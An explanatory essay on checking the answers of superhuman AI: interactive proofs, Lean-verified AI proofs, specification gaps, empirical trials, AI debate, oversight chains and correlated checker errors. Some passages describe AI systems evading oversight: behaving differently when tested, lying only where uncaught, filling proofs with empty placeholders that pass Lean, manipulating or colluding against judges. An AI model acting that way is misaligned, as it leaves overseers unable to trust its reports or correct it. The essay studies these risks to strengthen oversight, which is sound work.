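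Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no questions that are easy to check in this way NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid is enough evidence. Most experts believe that some questions in NP are much harder to answer than to check, but whether they are right is the unsolved P versus NP problem. The difference may also be smaller than they thought. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), in October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve one problem in NP.

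A "no" can be harder to check than a "yes". If a sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to show. Similarly, a proof that White can force a win in chess must cover every reply Black could make, not just one winning line. If Black has 30 possible replies at each of ten turns, there are about 590 trillion lines to cover.

### Questioning a stronger mind

A checker can sometimes get around this by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a prover who may have any amount of it, and tosses coins so that the prover can't predict the questions. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a famous example in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991).

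It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines, like a map of airports and the routes between them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabeling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs have the same structure by giving the relabeling. To show that they differ, it would seem to have to rule out every relabeling, and for 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10^18. Instead, the two sides can do this:

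1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the graphs have different structures, a strong enough prover can always answer correctly, because the shuffled graph matches only one of them. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, no matter how capable it is. A cheating prover therefore has a 1/2 chance of passing one round and a 1/2^20 chance of passing 20, which is less than one in a million.

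Being smarter doesn't help a system cheat, because the picture doesn't contain the information it needs. But the checker has to keep the coin toss secret. If people choose "at random" in their heads instead of tossing a coin, their choices are partly predictable, and a system that models people well could exploit that. A system with access to the checker's computer could look up the result.

Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) proves that the questions with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). "Reasonable" again means no more than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes the question of who can force a win in many games of limited length. In principle, then, a prover could convince a weak checker that a player can force a win in such a game, without the checker having to go through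 every line of play.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed a technique that turns a question into a claim about a sum, and Shamir extended it. A small example shows how the technique can expose a false claim. Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so their total is 4. Suppose the prover claims the total is 6.

The checker first asks for a formula in x that gives the sum of g(x, y) over y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula is 4x, which gives 0 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, for a total of 4. To defend 6, the prover has to give a false formula, such as 4x + 1, which gives 1 and 5. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 29, but the true value is 28, so the prover has to defend another false total. The checker next asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 7. The prover can't give the true one, 7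 + 14y, because its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 28. It might give 8 + 13y, whose values add up to 29. The checker picks a random y, say 5, and works out g(7, 5) directly. The answer is 77, but the prover's formula gives 73.

With two variables, the checker could add up the four values directly. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 values to add, but the checker would need only 100 rounds. A lie can go undetected only if, in some round, the checker picks a number at which the true and false formulas agree. If the highest power in the formulas is 3, they can agree at no more than three numbers. If the checker picks at random from a trillion numbers each time, the chance of missing a lie over the 100 rounds is at most 300 in a trillion.

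The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real AI system could act as the prover. An honest prover might have to add up all 10^30 values, which would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 additions a second. A system like AlphaZero, which judges a position partly by something like intuition, could be right that White is winning but unable to answer the checker's questions. The theorem also applies only to formal questions, and nobody knows how to turn "Is this drug safe?" into a sum. Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge are partly an attempt to extend these results to questions in ordinary language.

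### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians have the most experience checking answers that are too long for a person to follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring regions match. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that such a counterexample could contain none of them.

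Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody had done that for the computer's part of the four-color proof. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing what "proof" meant, because they were relying partly on something like an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a proof, and he thought that "the computer says" had much the same form.

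The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof. He argued that people need it only because they have to check proofs, so another reliable way of checking would do. Teller seems to be right that people can know a theorem is true without being able to survey its proof. But it matters a great deal how the computer is used. People are in the Martians' position if they believe a theorem because of the record of the AI system that announced it, but not if the system produces a proof that a separate program can check.

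Programs that check proofs are called proof assistants. Georges Gonthier used one to check a proof of the four-color theorem in 2005. Thomas Hales led a team that used others to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees had already spent years on that proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct.

Lean is the best-known proof assistant today. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. For example, Lean builds the whole numbers by starting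 at zero and repeatedly adding one. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel expands both sides until each is zero with one added four times.

A user who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will flag the gap. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proofs of ten long-standing problems, released in August 2026, contained no "sorry". Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, so a superhuman system's reputation or persuasive style can't affect the result.

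Until recently, the main obstacle to formalizing proofs was the amount of work. A formal proof is usually much longer than the human one, and large projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Now AI systems write most of the code. Computational Complexity mentions that Anthropic formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026 and that few people took much notice.

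### What mathematicians have confirmed

A week later, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

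Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

They had good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to believe the paper's proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. They first illustrate the problem with a simple claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof, which used the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. Lean accepted it, so a careless user might have concluded that the original proof was right.

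Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why is studying an argument that the computer didn't check.

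On October 6, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

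The rest depend on human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but expects some errors, possibly serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help people estimate how many errors remain. Even a model that is rarely wrong will make many mistakes if it tries enough problems. If it wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of 4,000 problems, and nobody caught them, about 40 of the 372 groups could contain a false result.

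Seven weeks after the release, experts still had a lot to check. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, but nobody had yet verified the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes a number theorist who welcomes the result because it simplifies his own work but doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. Infobae reports that another mathematician couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his favorite problems.

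Checking proofs like these is no longer easier than producing them. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, points out that almost anyone can get an AI to produce a subtly wrong argument, while finding the mistake may take years of mathematical training. For forty years, human experts missed the error in a single article, Walter's part of the classification of finite simple groups. A system that produces hundreds of manuscripts at once can easily overwhelm the few people able to read them.

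The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It states that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones at negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In October, OpenAI claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The weaker result follows immediately from the full hypothesis, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's proof is correct.

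Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no written proof. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Yet two organizations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an export, so any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't run. These precautions partly address a Computational Complexity commenter's worry that a swarm of AI agents might find and exploit a bug in Lean.

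The Riemann proof is the clearest case so far of people checking an answer that nobody fully understands, but such checking requires access to the proof files. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outsiders can only take the company's or the committee's word for it.

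### Is it the right statement?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes checking that meaning as the crucial part of verification that humans still have to do.

A small mistake in stating a theorem in Lean can cause trouble. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Someone who wrote "natural numbers" and forgot to exclude 0 would have written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could then "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, and Lean would accept the disproof.

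Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes two less obvious cases, both involving an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. One team asked an automated system to formalize the disproof, and the system filled a gap in Lean's library with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team finished a formalization that assumed two deep theorems without proving them. The second approach is honest as long as readers notice the assumptions.

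People are best placed to check an answer when they wrote the question themselves. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long, and people wrote it before anyone had a proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. So people had to understand only those few lines and the definitions behind them, rather than all 17 million lines.

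Checking an answer gets harder if the AI system also chooses the question. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of October's questions itself, because they are so specialized or go against what experts believed. If a theorem is about concepts that the system invented, people have to learn those concepts before they know what the system has proved. In an extreme case, Lean might confirm a theorem that no one could interpret.

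Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to prove software correct. Suppose they require a sorting program to produce a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. They can close this gap by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. But nobody could write a complete specification for a program that runs a hospital fairly.

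### Checking by results

People can check many informal answers by trying them out. Suppose an AI system designs a heart drug whose mechanism nobody understands. Doctors can give it to 1,000 patients chosen at random and a placebo to 1,000 others. If 60 patients die on the drug and 100 on the placebo, the drug probably works, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one trial in a thousand. Engineers can load a bridge with trucks before they open it, and anyone can wait to see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

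These tests are direct checks, and they don't become harder as the system becomes more intelligent. They work best when results come quickly, failures are common enough to show up, and people agree on what counts as success.

Some results appear only after a check would have ended. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth would have missed the cancers.

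Doctors can judge a drug by a measure that gives results sooner, but that measure may mislead them. In the 1980s they prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took the placebo. An AI system that searched for drugs using a fast measure could run into this problem repeatedly, since it would find drugs that improved the measure whether or not they helped patients.

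Rare failures are hard to rule out even when results are immediate. If something fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 5% only when n exceeds about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, people would need about three million tests without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, apply this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States kill about one person for every 90 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the manufacturer changed the software every few months, the earlier miles might no longer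 be strong evidence that the cars were safe.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Suppose a computer chip works perfectly unless it receives one particular 64-digit string of zeros and ones, which shuts it down. An engineer who tried a billion strings a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. The engineer might find the trigger much sooner by examining the design, but only if the engineer could understand it. An AI system that could detect tests would raise a similar problem, because it could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

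Some decisions can't be repeated. If a government follows an AI system's advice to raise taxes to avoid a recession, and no recession comes, the advice may have worked or been unnecessary. Economists can compare similar countries, but no two are identical. Single forecasts have a milder version of this problem. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. People would need to look at hundreds of such forecasts to see whether about 70% of the events happened.

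Other questions are difficult because people don't know what to measure. A new curriculum might raise test scores but make children less curious. People could observe both effects and still disagree about whether the curriculum was better. A more capable system might predict the effects more accurately, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement.

People might trust a system on questions they can't check because it has been right about questions they can. This is an indirect check, like relying on a surgeon's record, and it is often sensible. But skill at proving theorems may not carry over to tax policy. A system could also lie only where people can't catch it, and its record would look the same as an honest system's.

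The list below runs roughly from the kinds of questions that are easiest to check to those that people can't check, though difficulty varies within each kind.

1. Questions whose answers a short calculation confirms, such as the factors of a large number or the solution to a sudoku.
2. Formal questions that people have stated themselves and for which the system supplies a computer-checkable proof, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Interactive proofs belong here too, if the system can answer the checker's questions.
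3. Questions with quick, frequent and clear results, such as whether tomorrow's weather forecasts are accurate.
4. Formal questions that the system has stated itself, especially in terms of new concepts. A computer can check the proof, but people have to work out what it proves.
5. Long specialist arguments that nobody has formalized. Experts can check them, but slowly, and they may miss errors for decades.
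6. Questions about slow effects, such as whether a drug taken during pregnancy will harm the child twenty years later.
7. Questions about very rare or deliberately hidden failures, which ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.
8. Questions about what would have happened otherwise in a situation that occurs only once.
9. Questions on which people disagree about what would count as a good answer, even when they know all the results.

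## Can a second AI take the place of a second expert?

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon. Similarly, people who can't check an AI system's answer might ask another system to look for mistakes. This would help most with answers that people struggle to check themselves, such as long specialist arguments that nobody has formalized.

If a second AI checks the first, people have to trust the second. If they can't judge an answer, they may be equally unable to judge a criticism of it, and asking another system to check the criticism leaves them with the same problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this regress, in which an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, the claim that it has a flaw may itself be flawed, and so on.

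Human experts face the same regress, since examiners certify surgeons and somebody has to certify the examiners. It does little harm because a checker only has to be easier to trust than the thing it checks, and independent enough that it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. For example, Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is far less capable than the AI systems that write them, but people can inspect it. If AI checkers met both conditions, people would no longer have to rely on any single system, though they would still rely on AI.

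### How debate works

Irving and colleagues propose to end the regress with a debate. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning. The systems may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a false answer.

One of their examples is where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first system objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a system that knew of a better one could have won by naming it.

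In theory, debate can also settle questions that the judge could never work out alone. Suppose a system claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. It has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the system has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Two systems could narrow a dispute over a billion-step calculation to one step in about 30 rounds.

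If both systems play perfectly, debate can settle the same class of questions as interactive proofs, with an opponent replacing the checker's coin tosses. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of steps the judge must examine may grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds at most a few steps.

All this relies on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question. In their first small test, an image classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, which made lying harder than it is in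 conversation.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

In the dispute about primes, the opponent has to know which half contains the false figure. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this requirement can be a serious weakness. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", in which both debaters knew there was a mistake but neither could find it.

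They illustrate the idea with a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without factoring the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater can split that range in two and repeat the argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones.

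An honest argument can be long too. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The experts may be relying on concepts the layperson lacks, or on intuitions from many earlier cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose own reasoning may be short while the version people could judge is too long to write out. If one debater says a long argument is probably sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell who is right by checking a few steps. In an argument of a million steps with one mistake, 100 random checks have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

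*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into a few claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

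Suppose an argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since it picks a true claim nine times out of ten, its average gain is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten claims were true and the prover knew it, the prover would gain 0.1 every time. So the rules reward a prover for knowing its claims are true, but not for hiding a mistake where nobody can find it.

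Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid being beaten on average by any dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. To be sure of winning, an honest prover must be able to answer every claim in its own argument correctly, and the argument must be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies favor it is fairly stable, because 15 of those 60 results would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A proof of 1,000 steps is much less stable, because even if each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only about 37%.

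When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can defeat it even if it is correct. This is the safer way to fail, since people reject some true answers instead of accepting false ones. But if an AI system's most valuable answers depend on long chains of reasoning, people might have to do without those answers. The result is also purely theoretical so far. The first version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

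### Does debate help human judges?

The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges chose between two possible answers to questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposing answers, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a "consultancy", and 60% with no help. In a consultancy, a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, which was wrong half the time.

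These debaters had an advantage over the judges because they had read the story, not necessarily because they were more intelligent. The judges could have removed that advantage by reading the story too. They were therefore more like a patient who hasn't seen the scans than one who could never understand them.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it should, because people don't normally consult an adviser who has been told to give the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a tougher comparison, letting people consult a strong model that was free to give its best answer. In two studies with human judges, none of the more elaborate methods tested did better than this.

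Results are also weaker when judges start with false beliefs, a problem Irving and colleagues anticipated. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Neither copy had a text that the participants couldn't see, so their advantage over the participants was that they knew more or could reason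 better.

The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Guessing would score 50%, so debate took people from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. The percentages imply about 92 judges for debate and 80 for the single adviser, and with groups of that size, the difference between the final scores could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on the more confident ones, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing.

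AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with personas modeled on people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. So it isn't clear that people could hand the judging over to a weaker AI that they trust more.

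These experiments also leave the central claim about lying in doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with an AI, people who were unsure of their answer found true and false arguments equally persuasive. False arguments worked less well on people who were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence is poor protection against being misled. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, so the advantage of truth might shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

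That study had no opponent to expose the falsehoods, and an opponent may make a big difference. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges made more accurate decisions when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate decisions when a single adviser was more persuasive. Training systems to win debates could still teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues mention an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to manipulate the judge.

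### How large a gap can a checker bridge?

People who can't supervise a very capable AI system directly might do it through a chain of systems. They could check a modest system themselves, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue until they reach the system they care about. Each check would have to cover only a small gap in capability, but the chain would fail if any check failed. If four checks each worked 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time.

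Engels and colleagues used their three-phase curve, which relates general ability to skill at a task, to estimate how well such chains would work. They first had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. One was debate, with the judge as overseer. The other three tested whether the overseer could detect or stop a hostile system. They then calculated how likely a chain with the best number of links would be to succeed if the final system were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. With a gap that size, people comparing the two systems' answers would prefer the stronger one's about ten times out of eleven.

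| Task | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| The other three tasks | 9.4% to 13.5% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time. All the figures get worse as the system being overseen gets stronger.

More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. In one of the other tasks, though, the overseen systems gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. So the size of the gap a checker can handle probably depends heavily on the task.

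These estimates extrapolate from single contests to chains, and the contests were simplified games in which the researchers told the models to be hostile. The exact numbers don't mean much for real systems. But a chain has to work again for each new generation of AI. Even if it worked 95% of the time, the chance of getting through 14 generations without a failure would be less than half.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

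A second opinion is worth less if both experts tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction m of all errors, and let c be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The fraction that gets past both is:

m² + c × m(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker would miss 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but a correlated one would catch only 36.

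AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happened, so it is not a correlation of 0.6 in the sense of the formula.

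Some of this agreement might arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as AI. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance from each model's accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The models in both studies are now old, and multiple-choice tests may not reflect how models check long arguments. If the trend has continued, AI checkers have become less independent while people have come to need them more.

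Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. For example, one large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Choosing a judge from another company isn't enough to avoid this, because models from different companies can also be similar.

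Shared blind spots are a particular problem for debate, which often uses two copies of the same model. Neither copy can point out a mistake that both miss. Engels and colleagues also worry that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Two surgeons could also collude, but they have separate careers and reputations, while two copies of an AI system may have the same goals.

Using a variety of checkers can help. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the identical panels, but gave up wrong answers more often in the mixed panels. When the question allows it, people could also pair an AI system with a very different kind of checker, such as a proof assistant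 or an experiment.

People need known errors to find out how independent two AI checkers are. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers. This measures how much the pair's errors overlap on questions people can check another way, and the overlap could be larger on questions they can't. People could also plant mistakes in an argument and count how many get past both checkers, but they can only plant mistakes they can think of.

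## If a system is reliable, does it matter that no one understands it?

People who can't follow or check a system's reasoning may still know how often it has been right. Some philosophers think a good enough record is enough to justify relying on the system, since people also rely on surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow. Others reply that somebody understands the surgeon's reasoning, but perhaps nobody understands the system's.

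### The argument from human experts

Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that reliance on human experts can be a model for reliance on AI. Patients trust doctors because medical schools and licensing bodies have vetted them, and because doctors can lose their licenses, not because patients follow their reasoning. Ross thinks people want transparency in AI mainly to find out whether they can trust it, so they could do without transparency if they had another way to find out.

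She doesn't think this excuses every opaque system. Adapting Hardwig's description of the layperson, she sets three conditions for using one in an important decision: neither humans nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, no transparent system could do it as well in practice, and nobody could explain the opaque system in the time available. She expects these conditions to rule out many systems that organizations already use. She also wants an equivalent of medical licensing and several independently built systems whose answers people could compare.

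The comparison is weakest on track record. Ross concedes that licensing bodies earned their reputation over a long time, while opaque AI has a "short and checkered past". She suggests that the number of passes a system makes through its training data might substitute for time. But later passes repeat the same data, so they don't amount to a record of handling new cases.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust each other, and that they can trust only agents who can answer for what they do. On this account, if nobody can grasp how a neural network reaches its results, there is nobody to trust. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, offers a counterexample in AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Ortmann holds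 that biologists need evidence that the program is reliable, and they need trustworthy people to evaluate that evidence, but they don't need to trust the program as they would a colleague.

In a 2020 contest, teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and most of AlphaFold2's predictions came close to the measurements.

### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to people who don't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Boge distinguishes three levels of opacity, building on Humphreys's work:

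- A process is opaque to people who don't know all the relevant elements.
- It is essentially opaque to people who can't know them all.
- It is fundamentally opaque if no one can know them all.

Most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, and some may be incapable of learning to, as Hardwig suspected he was with relativity. But other surgeons can follow most of it. There might be no one who can do the same for a large neural network, since engineers can read every number in it without learning why it gave a particular answer. For a single patient who can follow neither, relying on an AI system may therefore be like relying on a surgeon, but the comparison may still fail for people in general, because they include other surgeons who can check the surgeon's reasoning.

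Heidari and Mohseni (2026) center their reply on this difference in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They accept dependence on a human expert because someone in the community has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them accountable. When no human understands an AI system's output, the community's understanding has a gap. Kim (2024) makes a similar point against Ross in *Can AI become an Expert?*. Other experts can review a doctor's reasoning, but even specialists can judge an opaque system only by indicators such as its accuracy. Kim goes too far in claiming that people have no access to an AI's reasoning, since Schut and colleagues extracted some chess concepts from AlphaZero, though these were only part of what AlphaZero had learned.

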